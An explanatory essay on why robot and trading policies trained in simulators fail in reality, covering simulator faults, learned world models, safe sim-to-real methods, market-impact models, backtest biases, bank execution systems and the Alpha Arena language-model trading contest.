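Simulated sensor data is usually too clean. A policy may train on the exact position of an object, whereas a real camera gives an estimate that changes with lighting and calibration. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on a robot hand, lists sensing among the four main gaps between simulation and reality, along with actuators, contact and situations absent from training. Mechanical problems can also affect what a robot senses. In *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), operators tilted the G1 humanoid's neck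 up by about 10 degrees, but it sometimes drifted back when the robot bent down, and the depth camera then produced images unlike any in training.

Safety equipment can also widen the gap between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real robots often have virtual walls, or a routine that stops them when communication fails, and that simulations usually leave these out. A policy trained without these safeguards may respond badly to them. They add that simulated people tend to follow simple scripts, unlike real people. This problem is even worse when simulating a market.

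### Policies that exploit simulator errors

Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more of a worry because it searches for whatever earns the most reward instead of sampling the errors evenly. If the simulated ground pushes back too hard when the foot is at one particular angle, a policy can gain speed by using that angle. Further training will make the policy use it more, which raises its score in simulation but worsens its performance on the real robot.

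*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt learned simulators for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 rows of recorded data. A learned simulator, or *world model*, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, instead of calculating it from equations. The simulators accurately predicted recordings they had not been trained on. When policies were trained inside them, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulators.

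The recordings contained no falls, so the simulators could not learn from them what a fall looks like. Even when given the true history of the robot's movements, they predicted only 0 to 12% of the falls that happened within the next 0.2 seconds. The failed policies had also moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' policy. A low replay error is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is fit for training. It measures accuracy in the states the old policy visited, but training pushes the new policy towards states where the simulator overestimates its performance. This also complicates safe data collection, because recordings of careful behaviour contain few of the failures that a learned simulator most needs.

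One defence is to restrict what counts as success. *ConCent* (2026) takes one real demonstration, works out which contacts occurred between robot and object, and trains the policy to reproduce that sequence. The policy then has less to gain from contacts that exist only in the simulator.

Simulator errors can also make a successful policy appear to fail. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten robot models on five simulated benchmarks and found frequent failures in which the policy put the object in place and the simulator then threw it out. When two simulated objects overlap slightly, the physics engine may remove the whole overlap in one step, which sends the object flying off at several metres per second. Zhou and colleagues trace these failures by replaying the episode exactly, then rerunning it with one engine parameter changed.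 A policy trained in a simulator with this fault could learn to avoid a good placement.

### Correcting the simulator and adapting to the robot

Better measurements cannot fix a simulator whose equations are wrong, such as one that treats cardboard as rigid when it actually bends. Engineers can instead train a network to predict the difference between the simulator's next state and the real one, then add that correction at every step. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such corrections for the air forces on fast drones and the bending of a soft robotic arm. A related method leaves the simulator unchanged and corrects the commands, using a learned model of the real robot to find the command that will produce the simulated movement. These corrections also come from recorded data, so they are least reliable in situations the robot has never been in.

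*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the humanoid maker Figure, describes a remedy applied on the robot itself. The company runs its policy's output through a control loop that measures and corrects the torque at each joint about a thousand times a second, so the motors behave more as they did in simulation.

The policy can also learn to identify the kind of robot and surface involved. In *rapid motor adaptation*, which *ReDex* (2026) uses for robot hands, a teacher policy first trains in simulation with access to values that no real robot can read directly, such as an object's mass. A second network then learns to estimate these values from recent joint positions and commands. For example, if the fingers lag behind their targets more than usual, the object may be heavy.

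In the stopping example, a robot that could identify its simulator in this way would not have to drive at 1 m/s everywhere. Across the widest range, it could drive at 1 m/s on the two slippery floors, 3 m/s with good grip and a short delay, and 2 m/s with good grip and a long delay. Its average reward would rise from 1 to 1.75 with no collisions. But a robot learns about friction only by pushing against the floor, so it would have to brake gently a few times before it could rely on the estimate in an emergency.

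Another approach is to model the simulator on the place where the robot will work. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task, including the room, the cameras and the objects, as an interactive simulation. The company checks each reconstruction by running the same actions in the simulation and in the real setting and comparing the outcomes. It then varies the lighting, clutter, physics and object positions to produce thousands of versions. Reconstruction reduces how much randomization has to cover, though a scan of a cable shows its shape much better than its stiffness.

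Learned world models replace the physics engine altogether. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) train robot policies inside a model learned from real video and recorded actions, and ask whether this can produce better real-robot performance than training in an ordinary simulator. Such a model can learn how cardboard bends from video, without anyone writing an equation for it. Given the ANYmal audit, the first thing to check about any such model is how many failures its training data contain.

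### Counting uncertainty as harm

All of these methods aim to make the policy work, but a policy can work well on average and still break a safety limit. *SPiDR* (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization; As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the uncertainty about the sim-to-real gap to the constraint cost. The goal is a policy that trains only in simulation and keeps its expected constraint cost within a budget d the first time it runs on the real robot.

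Ordinary domain randomization can fail even when every simulator is close to reality, if they all underestimate the danger. In one example, the robot chooses between two actions. The first earns more reward but leads to a harmful state 60% of the time in every simulator, compared with 50% for the second. The limit is 60%, so training picks the first action. In reality, both probabilities are ten percentage points higher, so only the second action is acceptable.

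The size of such an underestimate has a limit. If J_c is the expected constraint cost, then

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\!\left[D_{\xi}(s,a)\right]$$

D_ξ(s, a) is the distance between what simulator ξ predicts after action a in state s and what really happens. L measures how sharply the expected future cost changes between nearby states. The inner average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. When γ is 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large total error.

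Nobody can compute D_ξ without data from the real robot. As and colleagues replace it with the disagreement among n simulators about the next state, and add this to the cost during training:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}\left(s'_{1,j}, \ldots, s'_{n,j}\right)$$

Here s'_{i,j} is the jth component of the next state that simulator i predicts, and λ sets how pessimistic the training is. Training then maximizes the policy's average reward while keeping the average enlarged cost within d. In the stopping example, the four simulators in the middle row predict stopping distances of 0.63 to 1.45 m at 3 m/s, but 0.08 to 0.23 m at 1 m/s, so the penalty would fall mostly on the higher speed. Unlike a blanket reduction in speed, the penalty leaves the robot free to act normally wherever the simulators agree.

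As and colleagues prove that the policy keeps to the budget on the real robot if the penalty is at least as large as the worst gap between any simulator and reality. A penalty based on disagreement among simulators meets this condition only when the real robot is close to the simulated ones. If every simulator treats cardboard as rigid, their predictions will match but be wrong. The researchers' bound includes a term for this kind of mismatch, and adding more simulators does not remove it.

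SPiDR was tested on two real machines, with five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and its cost grew with the energy of the collision. The Go1 had to follow speed commands, and its cost rose by 1 on every step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines, and the Go1 result was the same with a second learning algorithm.

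The extra caution reduced performance little. On the Go1, SPiDR and ordinary randomization lost a similar amount of reward in the move to hardware. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the faster policies from ordinary randomization often overshot the target. SPiDR also completed all its Go1 trials without a fall, while RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe learning, completed about 12%. That comparison somewhat favors SPiDR, since RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomization.

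Simpler precautions did not work as well. In a simulated version of the car task, ordinary randomization still exceeded the limit after the range of the throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Training with a stricter limit, even zero, brought the real car closer to the original limit but not within it. The simulated car also provides some evidence against the worry about shared errors. SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit when trained on a simplified car with no tyre forces and tested on one with tyre forces and detailed motors.

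The choice of λ weakens the claim that the transfer is zero-shot. To set λ, As and colleagues suggest starting on the real robot with the largest value in a plausible range, then lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run can be safe if the starting value is high enough, but each reduction is a small experiment on hardware. With five or ten trials per setting, a team could easily lower λ slightly too far without noticing.

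### Zero-shot results so far

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better-documented results for a humanoid working from camera images. A G1 robot had to walk to a bowl in an unfamiliar room and pick it up. The team trained its control policy entirely in simulation, then ran it on the real robot without any adjustment.

A scripted controller with access to the exact position of everything in the simulator first produced 150,000 demonstrations in about as many simulated scenes, equivalent to roughly 650 hours of robot time. The policy learned to imitate these demonstrations using two cameras and the robot's joint readings. Every episode varied the textures, lighting, camera settings and object positions and added some noise to the commands. The listed variations do not include friction or motor delay, but a separate, already trained controller handled balance and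 walking.

Imitation stopped improving at 67% success in simulation, and increasing the demonstrations from 50,000 to 150,000 made no difference. Rayyan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful pickup and 0 otherwise. The robot tried each task eight times from exactly the same starting state, and training shifted the policy towards the actions taken in the better attempts. Success in simulation rose to 83%. The method depends on perfect resets, which real hardware cannot provide.

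On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials (73.3%), compared with 17 of 30 (56.7%) before reinforcement learning. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 86%, and the improvement could partly be luck, though it matches the simulation. The bowl may also be an easy object. Rayyan and colleagues mention that MolmoBot, a related system from Ai2, has a reported success rate of 100% on bowls and 66.8% on a varied set of objects. Their own version for many objects reached 62% in simulation and was noticeably less reliable on the robot.

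A design change that moderately lowers a policy's success in simulation can make it fail completely on a real robot. The imitation policy's success in simulation fell from 67% to 42% with a different pretrained network for processing the camera images, and to 45% when the policy commanded absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current position. On the real robot, both versions failed all ten trials of the full task. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a policy with a true success rate of 42% would fail ten times in a row only about 0.4% of the time.

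Published results differ widely in how much testing stands behind them:

| Source | Robot and task | Real-world tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayyan and colleagues | G1 humanoid walks to a bowl and picks it up | 30 trials | 73.3% success |
| Rayyan and colleagues | The same robot, starting within reach of the bowl | 22 trials | 77.2% success |
| As and colleagues | Go1 quadruped follows speed commands | 10 trials per policy | Within the harm budget, no falls |
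| World Labs | Four types of robot handle cables, test tubes, markers and pencils | Five one-hour runs | No failures or human intervention |
| Figure | Ten humanoids walk with the same policy | No trial count | Company demonstration |

The last two rows are companies' accounts of their own products. An hour without help is impressive for cable handling, but World Labs does not say how many attempts the five runs came from. Success rates are also a poor measure of harm, because a robot that misses the bowl and one that falls on someone each count as one failure.

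### How accurate does a simulator have to be?

Recht writes that "no one knows" how detailed a simulator needs to be. More physical detail doesn't always help, though engineers tend to assume it does. He gives an example from autonomous driving, in which a simple and inaccurate model of a car's motion worked as well as a more detailed one. But safe operation can depend on some small feature of the system that a simulator gets wrong, even if the simulator looks realistic. He writes that a model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", and engineers usually can't tell in advance where those are.

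Part of his argument concerns measurement. An expensive robot always runs with a low-level controller switched on for its own protection, so recordings show the robot and the controller together. Let x be the robot's lean from upright, and let the controller push back in proportion to it with strength k:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_{t+1} = (a - bk)\,x_t$$

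Suppose k is 0.4 and the recording shows the lean shrinking to 0.8 of its size on every step. A robot with a = 1 and b = 0.5 would match this recording, and so would one with a = 1.2 and b = 1. If a new policy corrects more strongly, with k = 2.5, the first robot's lean shrinks to a quarter of its size on each step, but the second robot swings from side to side, 30% further each time, until it falls. An engineer could tell the two apart by adding small test signals directly to the motor commands, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that manufacturers often restrict access to the controllers that produce those commands.

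World Labs sets a lower standard, which many teams could meet. A simulator must rank policies in the right order and show where they fail, but it need not reproduce their real success rates. The company tested versions of a policy on a task in which one robot arm hands a cube to another. It ran 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials for each version, and reports that the rankings agreed. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that, once they had fixed the physics engine's contact errors, the simulated ranking of five models followed their ranking on a real robot.

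Neither result contradicts Recht, because both teams needed real trials to find out that their simulators were good enough. Even the best policy in a correct ranking may be unsafe, since all of them may exceed the harm limit. The trials also validate the simulator only for the kinds of policy the team has tested. Further training can take a policy into states where nobody has compared the simulator with the robot, as it did with the ANYmal, and the team then has to compare them again on hardware.

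## Learning to trade: market impact, simulators and real money

A market simulator has to reproduce other traders, who may change their behaviour when an agent learns to exploit them, unlike the floors, motors and cardboard in a robot's simulator. Testing in a live market costs money, and one trade is very weak evidence about whether the policy behind it is any good. Exploration may therefore be no easier in trading than in robotics, even though a bad order injures nobody and the owner can limit the loss.

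Researchers give learning agents two kinds of trading job. In *execution*, someone else has already decided what to buy or sell, and the agent chooses only when and how to place the orders. In *portfolio trading*, the agent also decides what to own. Execution is easier to make safe because the shares will be traded either way and the agent affects only the price.

### The order book and market impact

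A modern exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. A *limit order* names a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody matches it. A *market order* trades at once at whatever prices are available. The gap between the highest offer to buy (the bid) and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) is the *spread*, and traders usually treat the midpoint as the current price.

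In an example from RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, a trader wants 1,750 shares and will pay up to 166.01 for each. The order book has 500 on offer at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01, so the trader gets 750 immediately, and the remaining 1,000 join the book as an offer to buy at 166.01. The trader's own order has raised the price of the cheapest shares on sale from 166.00 to 166.02, an effect called *market impact*.

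Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, distinguish direct from indirect market impact. Direct impact comes from using up the offers in the order book. Indirect impact comes from other traders adjusting to the agent's trading. A trader who notices steady buying may raise their selling price, or buy first and hope to resell to the agent at a profit.

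### What an experiment costs

An agent that buys shares and then sells them back loses the spread even if prices don't move. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) assumes by default that each trade loses 5 basis points (0.05%) relative to the midpoint, so buying and selling back costs 10. An agent that explores at random and does this 20 times a day loses 2% of the amount it trades each time, before fees. If the agent borrows so that it trades ten dollars for every dollar its owner has put in, the 2% becomes 20% of the owner's money, and a 10% price move in the wrong direction empties the account.

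Impact makes large experiments disproportionately expensive. Empirical studies of large orders find that the price change grows roughly with the square root of the order's size:

$$I(Q) \approx Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

I is the price change by the end of the order, as a fraction of the price. Q is the size of the order, V is the normal daily trading volume, and σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change. Abbade and Costa put the constant Y between 0.5 and 1, depending on the market.

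With Y = 1 and a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.02 × √0.01, or 0.2%. An order for 4% moves it by 0.4%. The larger order pays twice the impact on four times as many shares, so its total cost is eight times as high. In a stock that trades $100 million a day, the two costs would be $2,000 and $16,000 if every share paid the full price change. (The first shares in an order cost less than the last, so the real figures would be lower, but the ratio would be the same.)

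An agent can explore more cheaply with small orders, but it then takes much longer to learn. Suppose it wants to measure its own impact, and each order takes one hour of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The price typically moves by about 0.78% in an hour for unrelated reasons. To distinguish an impact of 0.2% from that background, the agent needs about 60 orders, at a total cost of about $120,000. By the same formula, orders a hundred times smaller have an impact of only 0.02%, so the agent needs about 6,000 of them. These cost about $12,000 altogether, but only six fit into a trading day, so they take about four years.

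Even then, the agent has learned only about small orders. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (de Witt and Pakkanen, 2026) notes evidence that impact over very short times grows in proportion to order size rather than to its square root. An agent that extrapolates from tiny orders to large ones is therefore relying on a relationship between size and impact that may change in between.

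Other traders may copy a successful strategy or learn to exploit it. A robot's contact with a floor has no close parallel to this difficulty, because the floor's friction tomorrow does not depend on what the robot did today. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025) studies agents that continually offer both to buy and to sell, hoping to earn the spread. The thesis trains them against none, one, five and seven competing agents of the same kind, because market conditions can change without warning and make an earlier strategy ineffective. For an agent learning in a live market, experience that cost real money can therefore go out of date.

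### How slowly a live agent learns

The usual measure of a trading strategy is its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above what cash would earn, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A strategy that beats cash by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1. To judge whether such a result could be luck, statisticians divide the average by its own standard error, which gives the *t-statistic*. A value of about 2 is the conventional minimum for taking a result seriously. If returns in different years are independent, then after T years

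$$t = \frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \text{SR} \times \sqrt{T}$$

where μ and σ are the yearly average and standard deviation, and SR is the Sharpe ratio. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, t reaches 2 after four years. With a ratio of 0.5, it takes 16. Recording the account's value every minute instead of every day does not help, because the precision of the average depends on how long the record is.

That is the time needed to confirm that a single fixed strategy makes money. A learning agent has a harder task because it must compare many slightly different policies, and the differences between their returns are smaller than the return of any one. Four years of live trading per comparison is impractical, particularly if the market changes in the meantime. A simulator's speed therefore matters even more in trading than in robotics, provided that the simulator rewards the right things.

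### Replaying past prices

The simplest simulator, which traders call a *backtest*, replays recorded prices. The agent sees past prices one step at a time, chooses its trades, and receives the profit it would have made. A backtest can be reset perfectly and runs far faster than real time, but its prices don't respond to the agent's trades. An agent can buy half of a company in one minute at the recorded price, and the next minute's price will be the same as if it had bought nothing. Cheridito and Weiss point out that detailed order-book data can supply the direct impact, because the recording contains the offers that the order would have used up. The indirect impact is still missing, because the other traders in the recording never saw the order.

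A backtest can also have *lookahead bias*, which means that the agent uses information nobody had at the time of the trade, such as a company's later corrected accounts. Even the list of stocks can contain such information. Abbade and Costa test on the NASDAQ 100, an index of large companies on the NASDAQ exchange, and use its membership from about 2021 for data that begins in 2010. The agent therefore trains on companies that went on to do well enough to join the index or stay in it. They consider this bias mild, and their list at least predates the final test year.

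Language models have a version of the problem that better data cannot fix. According to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished in 2026, a model asked how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on text about what happened that month. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, a review of research up to the end of August 2026, mention work in which language models appeared to forecast financial facts that they were recalling. They also describe a celebrated machine-learning result whose excess return disappeared once other researchers corrected a lookahead error.

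Repeated testing creates false successes even when the data are clean. A worthless strategy has about a 2.3% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated worthless strategies has a 37% chance of finding at least one that does. Reinforcement learning tries thousands of policies, so a high score on the training data is weak evidence that a policy works. Data held back for a final test help only if the researcher doesn't test on them repeatedly.

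Researchers disagree about how bad the damage is. Zhu and Cai compare two large replication projects. In one, most of 452 published patterns in stock returns failed the usual statistical test, while the other reproduced nearly all of 319. The results differ partly because the projects used different definitions and thresholds. There is therefore little basis for trusting any particular backtest, though the literature does not show that all of them are misleading.

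### Adding a model of impact

A recording becomes more realistic if the simulator adjusts each price for the agent's own trades. Abbade and Costa released three training environments that do this, using daily data on the NASDAQ 100. In one, the agent can only buy shares it has the cash for; in another, it can also borrow and bet on falling prices; and in the third, it sets the fraction of the portfolio held in each stock. They trained agents with up to five standard algorithms and compared a flat fee of 10 basis points with a model in which the price change grows in proportion to the order's size. This model is steeper than the square-root law, since an order four times as large moves the price four times as far and costs sixteen times as much.

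The cost model greatly changed how the agents traded. With the flat fee, an agent using an algorithm called TD3 with its default settings traded 19% of its portfolio a day and paid about $200,000 a day in costs. With the impact model, the same algorithm traded 1% a day and paid about $8,000. Its return over the test period fell only from 22% to 18%, and its value fluctuated less. Under the flat fee, the agent had learned to trade heavily for very little benefit, much as a simulated robot can learn to gain speed from a fault in the simulated ground.

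The impact model did not always prevent this. An untuned agent trained with another algorithm, PPO, traded more as training went on. Its average order grew from 1% to 2.4% of a stock's daily volume, and its daily turnover grew from 2.2% to 7.9% of the portfolio. Tuning the settings kept both figures much lower.

The returns are harder to interpret. In the cash-only environment, the tuned PPO agent earned 34% with the flat fee and 25% with the impact model, while TD3's return rose from 24% to 30%. An equal-weighted NASDAQ 100 fund earned 19%. Each agent faced the same kind of costs in testing as in training, so PPO's 34% assumes that trades never move prices, and the experiment does not show what that agent would have earned if they did. The best Sharpe ratios were close to 1, which over a test of about a year gives a t-statistic of about 1, so the ranking of the algorithms could easily be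 luck. The fall in trading is much stronger evidence. In the environment with borrowing, every agent did worse than the fund under both cost models.

De Witt and Pakkanen apply the same idea to execution, with prices minute by minute. Their simulator uses 2022 data on about 400 large US companies and lets the impact of each trade fade. For an order that only buys, the extra price at minute t is

$$I_t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} G_0\, e^{-\ell/\tau}\; \gamma \sqrt{\frac{q_{t-\ell}}{V_{t-\ell}}}$$

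Here q is the number of shares the agent bought ℓ minutes earlier, V is the market's volume in that minute, G₀ and γ set the size of the impact, and τ sets how quickly it fades. If τ is 10 minutes, about 37% of the impact is left after 10 minutes and 5% after half an hour. An agent in this simulator has a reason to spread out its purchases, since each one raises the price of the next.

The agent's freedom was narrow. It started from an ordinary schedule that would complete the order on time, and each minute it could scale the planned trade anywhere from zero to double, in steps of 25%. It trained on January to September and then handled 4,900 simulated orders worth about $21 billion from October to December. De Witt and Pakkanen measured the slippage from the price at the moment each order arrived:

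| Policy | Average slippage, basis points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, convolutional network | 2.13 | 0.92 |
| Random speeding up and slowing down | 3.77 | 0.96 |
| Learned, simpler network | 3.78 | 0.93 |
| Fixed share of the market's volume | 4.07 | 0.97 |
| Schedule based on the usual daily volume pattern (VWAP) | 5.23 | 1.01 |
| Equal amounts every minute | 7.01 | 0.90 |

The best learned policy averaged 2.13 basis points, against 5.23 for VWAP, a standard industry method. On $21 billion of orders, the difference would be worth about $6.6 million. But a policy that changed speed at random also beat VWAP, so VWAP was easy to beat in this simulator. The best learned policy was 1.64 basis points ahead of the random one, and the standard error of that gap is 1.33 if the errors in the two averages are independent. They are probably correlated, since every policy handled the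 same orders, so an order-by-order comparison might be more conclusive. De Witt and Pakkanen report statistical significance against the three conventional schedules but not against the random policy. On a broader measure that includes the cost of holding the unfinished part of an order, both learned policies clearly beat the random one, at about 178 basis points against 218.

All of this happened in simulation, and the impact model explains only about 2% to 10% of the variation in one-minute price changes. The researchers left out about a third of the stocks, for which the model explained less than 2%. They describe the results as performance under the calibrated model, not as predictions of live trading.

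Their standard errors also indicate how large a live test would need to be. An average over 4,900 orders with a standard error of 0.92 implies that the slippage on a single order typically varies by about 64 basis points. To confirm an improvement of 3.1 basis points, a bank would need to run about 3,400 orders under each of the two policies, or about $15 billion of trading per policy at the study's average order size. Confirming an improvement of one basis point would take about 33,000 orders per policy. Unlike an exchange, the simulator can give both policies the same order in the same market.

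De Witt and Pakkanen then tried to produce nine specialist policies, one for each combination of low, medium and high volatility and liquidity (how easily a stock trades). On its own kind of stock, the best specialist had costs 10.3% lower than the general policy's. The worst, for volatile, thinly traded stocks, had costs 30.2% higher. They attribute this to having too little data on such stocks. A live agent could not easily collect more, because experimental orders move prices most in thinly traded stocks.

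### Simulating the other traders

In an agent-based simulator, prices come from the orders that simulated traders place in an order book. If the learning agent buys heavily, the other simulated traders may react to the changed book, so the simulator can produce indirect market impact without a formula for it.

ABIDES is one of the best-known simulators of this type. *Right Place, Right Time* (Olby, Bacalum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a market of tens of thousands of programs, some of which follow trends, some bet that prices will return to normal, and some trade at random. The paper adds that the value of a parameter governing market impact does not come directly from real data. An agent trained in ABIDES therefore trades against programs that react to its trades, but their reactions may be stronger or weaker than those in a real market.

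Cheridito and Weiss built a similar market to train an execution agent. The other participants are random traders, tactical traders who respond to imbalances between buy and sell orders, and one strategic trader with a large position to build or sell. The agent divides its remaining shares among a market order, limit orders at several prices and a portion it holds back. The simulator sells any shares left at the deadline at whatever prices are available. The trained agent earned more than standard methods in these simulated markets.

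Olby and colleagues use a commercial simulator from Simudyne, the company they work for, to do something that is impossible on a real exchange. They run the market once without the agent, then again with the same random numbers and the agent present. This splits the slippage ζ of a purchase into two parts:

$$\zeta = \left(\frac{\sum_t p^B_t v_t}{\sum_t v_t} - p_R\right) + \frac{\sum_t \left(p^E_t - p^B_t\right) v_t}{\sum_t v_t}$$

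The agent buys v_t shares at time t and pays p^E_t. In the run without the agent, the price was p^B_t. The reference price p_R is the price the trader was aiming for. The bracket is *market risk*, the price change that would have happened without the agent, and the second term is the agent's own impact. If the reference price is 100.00, the undisturbed market averages 100.10 and the agent pays 100.15, then 10 basis points of the slippage are market risk and 5 are impact.

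A real trader sees only the total of 15. Training on the impact alone removes most of the noise that makes live learning so slow, and this may be the greatest benefit of simulating the whole market. But it works only if the simulated traders respond as real ones would. Olby and colleagues adjusted their simulated traders until the market matched two days of trading in Hong Kong index futures in September 2023, on features such as the rate of orders, the spread and the pattern of price changes. Those features describe the market without the agent, and several different populations of traders could produce the same two days but react quite differently to a large new buyer.

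When tested in the same simulator, the learned strategies came close to the best available trade-off between average cost and risk. This is a reasonable check that the learning worked, but it cannot show that the simulator is accurate, and the researchers' employer has a stake in whether it is.

### Training against a set of possible impacts

If nobody knows the true impact, an agent can train against a range of possibilities. Domain randomization would do this by maximizing the average reward over the range. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, instead maximize the reward in the worst case:

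$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_u(s)$$

Each u is one way the real market's response could differ from the recorded data, and 𝒰 is the set of differences the agent has to allow for. The agent trains on ordinary historical prices, and at each step the method subtracts the harm that the worst u in 𝒰 would do.

The shape of the set matters. Earlier methods mostly used a ball centred on the recorded market, which treats errors in every direction as equally likely. But buying pushes prices up, and a set that also includes prices falling because of a purchase makes the agent prepare for something implausible. Ma and Huang use an ellipse, which they can stretch towards the plausible side:

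$$\lVert u - u_1 \rVert + \lVert u - u_2 \rVert \le \beta$$

The points u₁ and u₂ are the foci of the ellipse, and β sets its size. For several versions of this shape, Ma and Huang derive a formula for the worst case, so the agent does not have to search for it during training.

A set that is too wide makes the agent too cautious. Suppose a trade has an expected gain of 15 basis points before impact. The agent makes the trade if the set allows an impact of up to 10, but stays out if it allows up to 20, even if the real impact would be only 5. Ma and Huang say that neither their method nor the older ones can rule out this overcaution, and that a smaller set only makes it less likely.

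The agents trained on a year of data without market impact and were tested from June to December 2022 with simulated impact. On Microsoft shares, the ordinary agent lost money at an annual rate of 23.5%, the agent trained with the ball lost 15.1%, and the one trained with the ellipse gained 24.4%. On Meta shares, the ordinary agent gained 44.8% and the ellipse agent gained 90.8%, but the ball agent lost 5.7%, which shows how expensive too much caution can be.

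On a fund that follows the S&P 500 index, a simple rule that buys whatever has recently risen had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.60 for the ellipse. This is an exception to Ma and Huang's claim that the ellipse consistently had the highest ratio. The test also lasted only six months, so even the best ratio, 2.48 on Meta, corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 1.75. A separate experiment with a portfolio of several assets, in which market impact was also simulated, supports the method more directly. As the amount traded grew, the ordinary agent lost a rapidly increasing share of its money to impact, while the loss stayed small and stable for the agent trained with the ellipse.

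### What two banks say they did

Banks have put learning agents into real markets, and most public accounts of how they did so come from the banks themselves. RBC Borealis describes Aiden, an execution system it built with RBC Capital Markets. At each step, Aiden chooses how aggressively to trade, from trading immediately at the price on offer to doing nothing or withdrawing earlier orders, and a separate program turns that choice into a limit order. Aiden bases this choice on several hundred measurements, some of the market and some of its own recent behaviour and the shares it has left to trade.

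The reward depends on the difference between the price Aiden obtained and the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the period. This average is known only at the end of the period, so the learning algorithm has to determine which of many earlier choices helped. Aiden is trained with PPO, which limits how far the policy can change in one update. This makes learning more stable but doesn't limit how much money a bad policy can lose.

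According to RBC Borealis, Aiden could not start learning in the real market because it would have taken many years to collect enough experience and would have traded badly in the meantime. The team therefore trained it in a simulated market based on historical data, sometimes with several learning agents competing against one another. RBC Borealis does not report how much Aiden saved its clients or whether it keeps learning from its live trades.

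JPMorgan's LOXM is an older example. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), relaying a Financial Times report, says the bank had tested the system successfully in Europe and planned to extend it worldwide. Executives said LOXM had learned from billions of historical and simulated trades to carry out clients' orders quickly and at good prices. David Fellah, who led one of the bank's research groups, said JPMorgan limited the system's trading behaviour while it learned and kept it within the bank's general risk controls for electronic trading.

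That describes safe exploration in a real business, if the learning he meant included live trading. But the article doesn't give the limits, the losses during learning or the improvement that followed, so nobody outside the bank can tell whether the limits mattered.

Independent evidence about live trading is scarce across the whole field. Zhu and Cai find few audited records of AI systems trading real money, and conclude that no general type of AI system has publicly shown lasting profits after costs, across different market conditions and at a stated scale. They also cite evidence that hedge funds marketed as using AI lost some of their early advantage as the technology spread. Their conclusion covers only the public record, and a firm with a profitable system has good reason to keep it secret. It also concerns profits from choosing investments, which is much harder than saving two or three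 basis points on an order someone else has placed.

### Alpha Arena

The most public trial of AI models with real money is Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the startup Nof1. In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Nof1's description of the contest, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, explains that the models traded on their own, with identical instructions and only numerical market data. Four of the six lost money. The published final balances agree on the two winners but conflict on the losers:

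| Model | Balance according to Protos | Balance according to ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The left-hand column is calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The other column comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which credits its figures to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. There is no agreed set of final accounts, so the exact losses of the four losing models are uncertain. The overall result is similar either way, since the six models together lost 28% of their money by one count and just under 30% by the other.

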